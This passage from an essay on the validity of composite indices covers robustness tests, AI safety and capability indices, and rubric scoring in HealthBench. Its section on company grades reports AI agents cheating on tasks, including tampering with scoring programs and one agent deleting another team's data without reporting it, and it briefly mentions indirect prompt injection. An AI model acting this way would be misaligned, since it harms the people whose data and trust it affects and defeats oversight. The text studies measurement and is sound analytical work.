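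The audit did not test some important choices. In each AI Policy indicator, frameworks can earn up to 16 of the 22 points and initiatives the other six, so about 44% of the total before penalties (0.6 × 16/22) depends on what governments have written down. The audit varied the weight of the whole pillar but not this split or the size of the penalty. It also treated the World Bank's Rule of Law scores as exact, although the World Bank publishes margins of error for them.

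### Uncertainty in the indicators themselves

Even if everyone agreed on the method, the indicators might be too noisy to separate the countries. Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2009), in *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings*, tested this for three well-known country indices. They used a reflective model much like the one behind the World Bank's governance indicators, except that they allowed the errors of related indicators to be correlated. They then simulated many possible values of the hidden quality for each country and ranked the countries each time.

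The World Bank had praised three countries for their progress in its Doing Business ranking, which scored how easy regulations made it to run a company. The intervals contain 95% of each country's simulated ranks:

| Country | Official rank | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 18 | 14–60 |
| Saudi Arabia | 23 | 18–74 |
| Mauritius | 27 | 21–86 |

More than 100 of the 181 countries in that index were almost impossible to tell apart. In the Human Development Index, 31 countries had at least a 5% chance of belonging in the top ten, and none had more than a 75% chance. Høyland and colleagues could identify some of the worst performers in both indices with much more confidence.

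These intervals depend on the reflective model being right. If human development consists of health, education and income, a country with long lives and low incomes does well on one part and badly on another, but the model treats that difference as error. Høyland and colleagues reply that nobody can seriously believe three statistics are all there is to human development. That is true, but a formative index can leave things out without its components being effects of a single cause. Doing Business, which counted such things as the days needed to register a company and the documents needed to export goods, looks even more formative, so its intervals are probably too wide as a guide to what the index measured.

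They also conclude that the three countries' progress could not be statistically significant. This does not follow from the intervals for a single year. If an indicator has the same error for Georgia every year, that error largely cancels out when we compare Georgia's scores across years.

The study still gives strong reason not to trust small differences in rank. The University of Oslo's *Dubious rankings with great political significance* says it led the World Bank to present its rankings with slightly less certainty.

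### High correlations and narrow tests

Many builders summarise a robustness test with the rank correlation between the official ranking and an alternative. This correlation can be very high even when individual ranks are unreliable. Høyland and colleagues' median ranks for the Human Development Index correlated with the official ones at 0.995, despite the wide intervals around individual countries' ranks. If South Africa rose from 77th to 48th in the responsible AI index and the 29 countries it passed each fell one place, the correlation would still be 0.998.

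Changing the weights can also change the top places. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents protect private information when they use outside tools, combining several kinds of exposure into one score. Three alternative sets of weights gave rankings that correlated with the original at 0.93 to 0.98, but one set, which put more weight on private details in free text, changed the top three in the public half of the test. Someone choosing an agent would care much more about that change than about the correlation.

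A robustness test can also look reassuring because it varies the weights very little. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) scores industries on how much they stand to gain or lose from AI. Its robustness test drew 10,000 sets of weights, but no weight could move by more than five percentage points, and the test covered only five industries. The ranks moved by 0.19 places on average, which the paper says "confirms robustness". The test shows that small changes in the weights hardly affect the ranks of those five industries, but people who disagree about what counts as an opportunity could easily want weights that differ by 20 points.

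*Robust multidimensional welfare comparisons* (Athanassoglou, 2013) offers a better way to report such tests. Its method calculates the share of permitted sets of weights that rank one unit above another, and recalculates it as the permitted range grows. A number ε between 0 and 1 sets the range by requiring each weight to be at least (1 − ε) times its official value. In one example, the first unit scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four indicators and the second scores 4, 3, 2 and 1.5. With equal weights, the second leads by 2.625 to 2.5.

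| ε | Lowest permitted weight | Share of weights that put the first unit ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.5% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 18.75% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 41% |
| 1 | 0% | 46% |

A builder who stopped at ε = 0.1 could call the second unit's lead fairly safe, while one who allowed any weights would find that it holds under only about half of them. Athanassoglou proved that widening the range of weights never reduces the share that favours the unit trailing under the official weights. Builders can therefore make a ranking look more robust by testing a narrower range, so readers should check the range before they trust the result.

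### What AI company indices publish

The Future of Life Institute describes no robustness analysis in the methodology of its AI Safety Index. Outsiders can do a rough one by leaving out one domain at a time and averaging the letter grades for the other five. The top four companies keep their places all six times, which supports the institute's main finding about which companies lead. xAI moves between fifth and seventh, though rounding already makes the order of the three companies in those places uncertain.

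Outsiders can't do much more than that. They can't properly test a geometric mean because six companies have an F for existential safety, and an F counts as zero even if the average behind it is slightly higher. They also can't check how the ranking changes when one reviewer is left out, which is probably the most important test for a panel of seven. The institute could run both tests in an afternoon and publish the resulting ranks without revealing any reviewer's grades.

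The Foundation Model Transparency Index team publishes every company's score on every indicator, so anyone can recompute the ranking with other weights. Mushkani includes sensitivity analysis among the methods for the AI Pluralism Index. The range between that index's evidence score and its optimistic score already tests the effect of one choice, how to treat missing evidence.

Some builders of indices for AI systems leave it to later studies to test how far rankings depend on their choices. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) proposes a governance score for robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. The formula has 22 adjustable weights, none calibrated against data. The paper recommends that future studies compare rankings under at least three sets of weights and report any reversals. It also reports the score for each dimension next to the total, so users who disagree with the total's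 weights can ignore it.

### Stable rankings of the wrong thing

A robustness analysis covers only the alternatives its authors thought of and were willing to try. More importantly, all the alternatives normally use the same evidence. If one company scores at least as high as another on every indicator, and higher on some, no set of positive weights can reverse their order, even if the indicators are unrelated to the construct.

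An index that combined the page and word counts of safety policies would pass almost any robustness test, even though it would measure only their length.

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) scores how well countries have prepared for the possibility that AI systems could have feelings. Its ranking correlates at 0.995 with an equally weighted version and at 0.982 with one based on geometric means, which moves countries by about one place on average. By the usual standards, this is a very robust index. But no country has yet dealt with an AI system that everyone accepts is sentient, so nobody knows which laws or professional training would help. The tests show that the builders' weights hardly matter, but they can't detect whether the index's six categories leave out whatever turns out to matter most.

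Norway stays first in the responsible AI index throughout the published interval, so its lead does not depend on a particular choice of weights. But Adeleke and colleagues state that the index does not directly assess whether policies work or how AI systems affect people's rights. Norway could therefore lead under every method in the audit even if its AI policies had little effect.

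## Checking an index against outside evidence

Robustness tests reuse the evidence already in an index, so they can't show what that evidence measures. Showing that requires comparing the scores with information from outside the index, and psychologists look for three kinds.

Convergent evidence is agreement with another measure of the same construct that uses a different method. If the AI Safety Index measures how safely companies operate, companies with high grades should tend to release models that behave well when outsiders test them. Discriminant evidence is that the scores do not closely track a different construct, so the grades should not simply follow a company's size, fame or technical lead. Predictive evidence is that the scores forecast something the builders did not know when they calculated them. For example, companies with high grades in 2026 should have fewer serious incidents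 in 2027 than companies of similar reach with low grades.

One kind of outside evidence is rarely enough to validate an index. An index that scores companies on the length of their safety policies would probably correlate with a survey that asked them how detailed those policies were. But it would also correlate with the size of their legal departments, which is good reason to doubt that it measures safety.

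### Safety scores that follow capability

The best-known discriminant test in AI comes from *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues. They scored dozens of language models on general capability, using the first principal component of the models' results on common capability benchmarks, and correlated these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore raise a model's scores on these safety benchmarks by making it larger, and present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety.

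A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability shows that the benchmark adds little information beyond a capability test, and that a rising score is poor evidence of safety work in particular. The benchmark can still measure safety. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, and patients benefit whatever the cause. A low correlation shows even less on its own, because random safety scores would also be unrelated to capability.

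A more useful standard is that a safety index should agree more closely with other measures of safety than with measures of capability. Campbell and Fiske's test for distinguishing psychological traits uses the same kind of comparison.

The AI Safety Index resembles a capability ranking. Its top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also had the top three models in the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, in the same order. Three companies would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, so the matching order is weak evidence. The gap between these three and the rest is harder to attribute to chance. Rich companies can afford both strong models and large safety teams, and companies with more dangerous models have more reason to employ such teams. Successful companies may also benefit from a halo effect, which critics suspected in the World Bank's governance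 indicators. Separating these explanations would require a group of companies with similar capabilities but different safety practices, and nine companies are too few to form one.

### Separating ability from size and error

Capability indices also need discriminant evidence. A high average on mathematics benchmarks might reflect mathematical ability, model size or mistakes in the tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compares three ways of telling these apart.

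Social scientists have used latent factor models, which are reflective models that treat benchmark scores as the effects of one or more hidden abilities. They allow for measurement error, but they were designed for people, who don't differ in size a thousandfold as language models can. When researchers apply latent factor models to language models, the main hidden ability is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

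Suppose two benchmarks correlate with the logarithm of model size at 0.9 and 0.8. If size were the only thing they shared, they would correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An actual correlation of 0.75 looks like strong evidence of a common reasoning ability. After removing the part that size explains, the correlation is only:

(0.75 − 0.72) / √[(1 − 0.81)(1 − 0.64)] = 0.11

Computer scientists start from scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size. One version uses principal components analysis to compress many benchmark results into a few capability scores, then uses those scores to predict results on new tasks. But principal components are chosen to explain as much of the variation as possible, including variation caused by errors in the benchmarks, and the main component tends to be size.

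Kearns combines the latent factor model and the scaling-law approach in a "structured capabilities model". In it, an AI model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities produce its benchmark scores, with some error in each score. The equations therefore treat size separately from ability. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores, the combined model fitted better than the latent factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor that had stood in for size disappeared. The combined model also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitting data more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

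This is progress, because a statistical model that had only fitted the quirks of its benchmarks would have predicted scores on new ones badly. But the test still used benchmarks, so it doesn't show that the estimated abilities predict how well an AI model would prepare a tax return. The method also requires the size of each AI model, which several leading developers keep secret.

Kearns hopes that using many benchmarks will dilute the faults of individual ones through the law of large numbers. Like a plain average, this doesn't remove errors that the benchmarks share, and a hidden-ability model may well count high scores from memorised answers as ability.

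*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, uses a simpler hidden-quality model to build a capability index. Each AI model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a is 1, an AI model with an ability of 3 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 2 and 27% on a benchmark of difficulty 4. If two such models were each tested on a different one of these benchmarks, a plain average would put them 46 points apart. The formula gives both an ability of 3, provided that enough other models have been tested on both benchmarks to establish how difficult each one is. This makes it possible to compare models from different years, which are rarely tested on the same benchmarks.

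Stating the assumption that ability is one quantity also lets other people check it. If it is true, a model's results should fall close to the curve on every benchmark. A model that scores far above the curve on one benchmark may have memorised the answers, or may be especially good at something that a single number leaves out. The weighted average in the Artificial Analysis index can't be used to spot such results, because it provides no expected score to compare them with.

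### Company grades and how often models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published the results of tests on individual models six months after the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer index. The index's reviewers can't have seen those results, so the tracker is a reasonable source of convergent evidence.

One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The agent might tamper with the program that scores its work, or cross a boundary it should have respected. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant.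 Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated and averages it over the scenarios.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) places open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. According to Faisal, the rates for the four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. Five companies can therefore be compared with the safety index.

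| Company | AI Safety Index score | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 4.1% each; Claude Opus 5, 14.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol, 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 4 Neon, 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Between 16.6% and 44.1% |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.7, 50.9% |

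If we use each company's best result, the two rankings differ only in the order of Anthropic and OpenAI, and their rank correlation is 0.9. Only five of the 120 possible orderings of five companies agree with the index this well or better, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

However, this result depends on which model represents Google. With Gemini 3.8 Flash in place of Gemini 4 Neon, Google falls to last and the rank correlation drops to 0.6. A correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in six. For cheating, at least, the version of the model can matter as much as the company that made it. Cheating rates among Google's models span 55 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7, and Anthropic's rate fell by ten points between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

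A company's score may still reflect the process that produces its models, so a regulator could reasonably use it to decide which company to inspect. It wouldn't help a customer choose between two of Google's models, because both have the same company score. The customer would need test results for the models themselves.

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is also less certain than it looks. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, which has the same rate as Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% falls just below that interval, but it also has a margin of error. A model would average 0.8% over 25 scenarios if it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24, so a slightly different choice of scenarios could change the figure substantially.

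An earlier set of tests gave the opposite order. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its evaluations of hacking skills, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions, and because the monitor may miss some cases, the institute treats the rates as lower bounds. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports the rates for five models:

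| Model | Developer | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

Each OpenAI rate comes from 475 runs. If each Anthropic rate also came from 475 runs, and the runs were independent, the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview would be about three times its standard error. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 would be only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

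These results agree with the safety index about the top two companies, while Gray Swan's disagree. But the two studies tested different models on different tasks, with different definitions of cheating. OpenAI may have reduced cheating between GPT-5 and GPT-6, or its models may cheat more on hacking puzzles than on office work. Testing the same models on both sets of tasks would show which explanation is right.

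A model that does well on one safety test may do poorly on another. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Using that benchmark for the comparison would have led to a different conclusion about Google.

### Practice, behaviour and risk

The safety index and the cheating test probably measure related but different things. The Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to make clear which internal body can halt a release. Either change might prevent a disaster, but neither would affect how often a finished model cheats when it tidies up files. The institute also says that Alibaba Cloud, which came sixth and has no published safety framework, had better benchmark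 results than expected. A moderate correlation between the index and the behaviour tests is therefore about what we should expect. If the correlation were nearly perfect, the domains on governance and planning would add very little.

A company's safety practices also differ from the risk it presents, which depends partly on what its model can do. Suppose one company's model could succeed in one in ten attacks and its safeguards stop 99% of those, so that one attempt in 1,000 causes harm. Another company's model could succeed in one attack in 1,000 and its safeguards stop half of those, so that one attempt in 2,000 causes harm. The second company presents half the risk of the first, even though its safeguards are far worse.

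In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because their capabilities were limited. That verdict is poor evidence of good safety practice, and it might not hold for the next model. Mistral came last in the safety index, but its models may present less risk of catastrophe than those of companies with much better grades, because they are less capable. Mistral Large 4 scores less than half as much as GPT-6.2 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index.

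A reader who takes the safety index as a ranking of risk could get the order wrong even if every grade is a fair judgement of practice. To test the index as a measure of practice, researchers would need outcomes that depend more on practice than on capability, or at least a comparison between models of similar capability.

### Predicting what the index leaves out

Catastrophe is the outcome that matters most for a safety index, but it is nearly useless for testing one. If nine companies operated for five years without a catastrophe, the record would cover 45 company-years. Assuming the risk is the same and independent in each company-year, an annual risk of up to 6.4% per company would still be consistent with that record at 95% confidence. We couldn't tell from such a record whether a company with a C+ is safer than one with an F.

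Smaller incidents are common enough to count, but comparisons between companies should account for how many users each has. A company with 12 incidents and 600 million users has two incidents per 100 million users, while one with three incidents and 50 million users has six. Open companies may also report incidents that secretive ones conceal, so higher scores on an index that rewards disclosure could go with more reported incidents even if the index measures safety accurately.

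In *AgentPulse*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) scored 50 AI agents on benchmark performance (35% of the score), adoption (25%), online sentiment (20%) and the health of the surrounding software project (20%). To test the index without waiting for future outcomes, they built a smaller score from only the benchmarks and online sentiment, and checked whether it predicted signs of popularity that it did not contain. They used the 35 agents with public code repositories on GitHub.

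| Sign of popularity | Rank correlation with the smaller score |
|---|---|
| Stars from GitHub users | 0.52 |
| Questions on Stack Overflow, a programming forum | 0.49 |
| Installations in the code editor VS Code | 0.44 |

Leaving the tested signals out of the score is sensible, since a score that includes GitHub stars is bound to correlate with them. But the result is modest. With 35 agents, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from roughly 0.23 to 0.73, and only 11 of the agents had any VS Code installations. The word "predicts" is also slightly too strong, because the test compares different signals from the same period and does not forecast later ones.

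The smaller score and the outside evidence are less separate than Gao and colleagues suggest. They write that the score contains no signals from GitHub, but their sentiment measure uses text from GitHub Discussions and Stack Overflow, among other sites. Popular agents generate more discussion on both. The measure uses the tone of the comments, not their number, so the overlap may not matter much, but excluding those two sites would have made the test cleaner.

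The choice of agents matters more. Across all 50, adoption has almost no correlation with benchmark performance (0.05) and a slightly negative one with sentiment (−0.29). The positive results come from a group that excludes the 15 agents without public repositories. Gao and colleagues exclude them for a fair reason, since a closed product such as OpenAI Codex has no GitHub stars to count. But the full index includes these agents and gives them zeros for signals they can't have. Among the 11 agents with published results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, the closed product Devin ranks third on the benchmark but ninth in the composite. Across those 11, the composite's correlation with the benchmark is 0.03.

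Gao and colleagues disclose all this and warn that the 11 agents are not typical. Even a perfect result would not have been direct evidence of which agent does the best work, since people may star an agent because it is good, cheap or fashionable. The test supports reading the smaller score as a rough guide to popularity among programmers.

The same design works on the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute reserves the Current Harms domain for demonstrated outcomes, so we can add up each company's letter grades in the other five domains and see whether the sum predicts its Current Harms grade. Across the nine companies, the correlation is 0.74, with a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.94.

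Nearly all of that correlation comes from the gap between the top three companies and the others. Among the remaining six, the correlation is 0.05. Meta and xAI have better grades than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for practices and plans, but worse grades for outcomes. Six companies are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and rounding makes the grades less precise. Still, the published grades give little reason to think that, among the weaker companies, a higher index score indicates better-behaved models.

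This check is also easier to pass than a test against outside evidence, because the grades for all six domains come from one panel and one set of grading sheets. A reviewer with a good general impression of Anthropic might raise its grades in every domain. The institute also gives a reason to expect some of its evidence to predict poorly. It found that public messaging by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' conduct, and it calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice.

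### When researchers use an index as a variable

Researchers often put a composite index into a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome changes with each of several variables. For example, a researcher might use a country index of AI governance to study whether good governance increases public trust in AI, while controlling for national income. *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices* (Millimet and Paloyo, 2026) shows that this can give wrong estimates of the effects of both governance and income.

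They start with the equation that the researcher would like to estimate:

y = α + βx* + γw + ε

Here y is the outcome, x* is the hidden construct, w is another, observable variable, and ε is everything else. The coefficients β and γ are the effects of x* and w on y. Since nobody can observe x*, the researcher replaces it with an index, x = λ₁z₁ + … + λₙzₙ, where the z's are indicators and the λ's are their weights. The difference between x and x* is the index's error.

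Suppose that trust depends only on governance, so that β is 1 and γ is 0. Governance and income both have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5. The index equals true governance plus an independent error, also with a variance of 1. A regression on the index and income will then tend towards these estimates:

- Governance: (1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (2 × 1 − 0.5²) = 0.43
- Income: (2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1) / (2 × 1 − 0.5²) = 0.29

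The researcher would underestimate the effect of governance by more than half and find an effect of income where there is none. The index misses part of what makes a country well governed, and rich countries tend to be better governed, so the researcher would attribute some of governance's effect to income. Adding more countries would not correct this error, and would make the researcher more confident in the false effect of income.

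Changing the weights can't correct both estimates. If the builders multiplied every weight by 0.43, the estimate for governance would become the correct value of 1, but the estimate for income would still be 0.29. Better indicators help. If the error had a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the false effect of income would fall to 0.125.

Millimet and Paloyo prove a general version of this. No linear index, meaning a weighted sum of indicators, can guarantee that all the coefficients in a multiple regression approach their true values as the sample grows. They call the result "near" impossibility because it has two exceptions. In the first, the other variable has no link to the construct beyond what the indicators already capture, which is plausible if an experimenter assigned that variable at random but not if it is national income. In the second, the index is too high where the construct's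 true value is low and too low where it is high, by exactly the amount that cancels the bias. Nobody can arrange this without knowing the true values.

The bias that the theorem describes can be small if the index is accurate or if the other variables have little to do with the construct. To see how large it might get, Millimet and Paloyo simulated data with known effects, running each design 500 times. They counted how often a regression found a significant effect for the other variable when it had none, which should happen about 5% of the time. It happened in up to 81% of runs with an index that averages standardised indicators, and in up to 74% with standardised principal components. Both indices were quite good at detecting an effect of the construct, so a researcher who looked only at the index's coefficient might never notice a problem.

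Common ways of improving an index, such as adding indicators or weighting them by principal components, did not reliably help. As the number of indicators rose from 3 to 50, with each new one noisier than the last, the equal-weight average got much worse. Principal components analysis can also give more weight to noisier indicators. In one example, two indicators measure the same construct with error variances of 0.5 and 4. Without standardisation, the analysis gives them weights of 0.26 and 0.97, although weights of 0.62 and 0.08 would best predict the construct.

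Another remedy is instrumental variables, a technique that uses some indicators to correct for the errors in another. It is valid in a reflective model whose indicators have independent errors, but not in a formative model, because there the indicators used for the correction are themselves parts of the construct. Few AI indices come with a stated measurement model, so a researcher usually can't tell whether the technique is valid for them.

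Country indices of AI governance are especially prone to these problems because good governance tends to correlate with income, education and strong institutions, which researchers would want to control for. The Global Index on Responsible AI includes the World Bank's Rule of Law score among its indicators. If a study used the index and also controlled for the rule of law, both variables would contain the same data, and it would be hard to tell which had an effect.

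Millimet and Paloyo advise researchers to state their measurement model, justify each step in building the index, repeat the analysis with other defensible versions of the index, and release the indicators with the final scores. They warn that robustness checks can't fix a study whose measurement model is wrong. They add that researchers can avoid the problem by studying the index instead of the construct. A country's points contain no measurement error if the study is only about the points. A researcher could then report that countries with ten more points had higher public trust in AI, but could not tell governments that governing AI better would increase that trust.

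## Scores for single AI outputs and their provenance

Developers also build composite scores for single answers. They average these scores into a model's benchmark result or use them as a reward in training. The usual method starts with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, each worth a number of points. A person or another AI model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the sum of the points for those criteria.

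### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. The model has to write the next reply in each of 5,000 realistic conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark for Chinese medical models, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two example criteria. One awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. The other takes away 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

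The calculation has four steps, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out:

1. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Negative points are for things a reply should not contain.
2. A grader model takes one criterion at a time and decides whether the reply meets it. There is no partial credit.
3. The score for the conversation is the sum of the points for all criteria met, including the negative ones, divided by the sum of the positive points available.
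4. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations. An average below 0 counts as 0.

Suppose a conversation has three positive criteria, worth 7, 5 and 8 points, and the warfarin criterion is worth −8. A reply that meets only the first two criteria scores 12/20, or 60%. A reply that meets all three but recommends the double dose scores (20 − 8)/20, which is also 60%. As with any weighted sum, a dangerous reply can get the same total as one that is only incomplete.

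A criterion's points alone don't determine how much it counts toward the average, because every conversation has equal weight. A criterion worth seven points makes up half the score in a conversation with 14 positive points, but only a tenth in one with 70.

In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues used the rubrics to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness, which includes caveats and warning signs. A summary of about 280 words is bound to leave things out, so the accuracy figure is a better guide than the total to whether Google's summaries are correct. The total also doesn't show the most worrying result, which is that where physicians had written a criterion against a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made that claim.

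### How well the grader agrees with physicians

OpenAI used macro-F1 to measure how well its grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "met" and one for "not met". Each F1 score combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with the share of true cases it finds. Perfect agreement gives 1, and guessing at random while saying "met" as often as physicians do gives 0.5.

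Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's comparison on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 for agreement with the physicians, who scored 0.681 for agreement with one another. The model is therefore about as good a grader as another physician, but this is a low standard. If all graders say "met" equally often, the two scores correspond to kappas of only about 0.41 and 0.36.

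Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians. Usually two physicians had judged the same reply against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so correcting for them would hardly reduce disagreement. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but did not rise when the medicine was uncertain. OpenAI could therefore reduce disagreement by writing clearer conversations, although missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of it.

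Borgohain and Mariathas treat another 81.8% of the variation as noise in how physicians judge particular cases. This figure is too high because their model has no term for reply quality, so it also includes real differences between good and bad replies. If two physicians disagree 22% of the time, disagreement accounts for about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18, or roughly 60%.

Random disagreements mostly cancel out over thousands of conversations, but a consistent difference in strictness between graders does not. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, physicians and three AI models graded the same answers with the same rubrics. They agreed well on individual criteria, at 0.81 to 0.83 after correcting for chance, but the physicians' total scores were about 7 points higher, mainly because the physicians and models differed on the positive criteria.

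### Errors that no criterion covers

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether HealthBench scores fall when an answer contains a serious mistake. They had OpenAI's o3 model answer 500 of the questions, then used a second model to make copies of the answers that each contained one clinical error but were otherwise unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses and missed drug interactions. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

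Most often, both versions got the same score. Farrow and colleagues gave the rubric 1 point when the original scored higher, half a point for a tie and 0 when the version with the error scored higher. The average was 0.599, which means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. An average of 0.5 would mean the rubric could not tell the two apart. The result was close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI benchmark of 525 physician-written conversations. It has only about two criteria per conversation, so there are fewer chances for one of them to cover the error.

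Dosage errors were among the hardest to detect, although the clinicians agreed they matter. A physician writing a rubric can require a reply to recommend the right drug, but can't list every wrong dose in advance. Ties were still the most common result when Farrow and colleagues switched grader models, so the main problem is what the criteria leave out.

They also checked each claim in an answer against a web search. This caught the inserted error in about 78% of the 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

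The study shows that a high HealthBench score is weak evidence that a reply contains no dangerous mistake. It cannot show how often HealthBench overrates a reply, because the inserted errors may differ from the ones that models make naturally.

### Longer answers meet more criteria

Developers still use HealthBench to compare new models. In *KMed-31B Technical Report*, published in November 2026, Heo, Han, Lee and colleagues report results for HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. Their own medical model came first with 51.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 42.3%. They did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Their figures are not comparable with OpenAI's original ones because they used GPT-5-mini as the grader.

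The lead also depends on ignoring length. A longer reply has more chances to meet a positive criterion, so OpenAI introduced a correction with HealthBench Professional:

adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000)

Length is in characters. For HealthBench Hard, c is 0.0000784, so each extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 7.8 percentage points. The table shows results for models answering without extended reasoning. The lengths follow from the difference between the two scores.

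| Model | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 4,100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 1,700 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 2,800 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 23.0 | 18.5 | 2,600 |

KMed-31B falls from first place to third. It would stay ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol only if the length penalty were less than about 1.3 points per 1,000 extra characters. HealthBench Professional deducts 2.9. The right penalty depends on how much readers lose by having to read more, so setting it is a value judgement, like setting any other weight.

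Training a model on the scores makes the problem worse. When Heo and colleagues rewarded a model for each criterion it met, its answers were about twice as long as when they rewarded it with one overall mark from a grader that read the whole rubric. Rewarding each criterion produced a higher unadjusted score on HealthBench Hard (56.2 against 50.5) but a far lower adjusted score (3.8 against 31.9).

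This effect comes mostly from the scoring rule and does not require graders to favour long answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) examined about 541,000 judgements by 21 model graders. When the graders compared two answers directly, their measured bias towards the longer one was below 0.011.

### Whether separate marks are really separate

Many rubrics ask for several marks for the same answer, and a halo effect can pull those marks together.

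Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 AI models for halo using 977 Brazilian practice essays, each with marks for five writing skills. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between a grader's marks for different skills, after allowing for the essay's quality and the grader's strictness. Among six cheaper models, the median was 0.31 when they marked all five skills in one request and 0.16 when each skill had its own request.

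Human graders show halo effects too, and it is still unclear whether they or the models are more prone to them. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the models were at least as prone as trained people. A later check, in which both marked the same English essays for the same traits, suggested that the models were less prone.

HealthBench's practice of grading one criterion at a time should therefore help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method for the same reason. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that graders tend to ignore whatever the rubric leaves out, and that adding dimensions creates more ways for the dimensions to interfere with one another.

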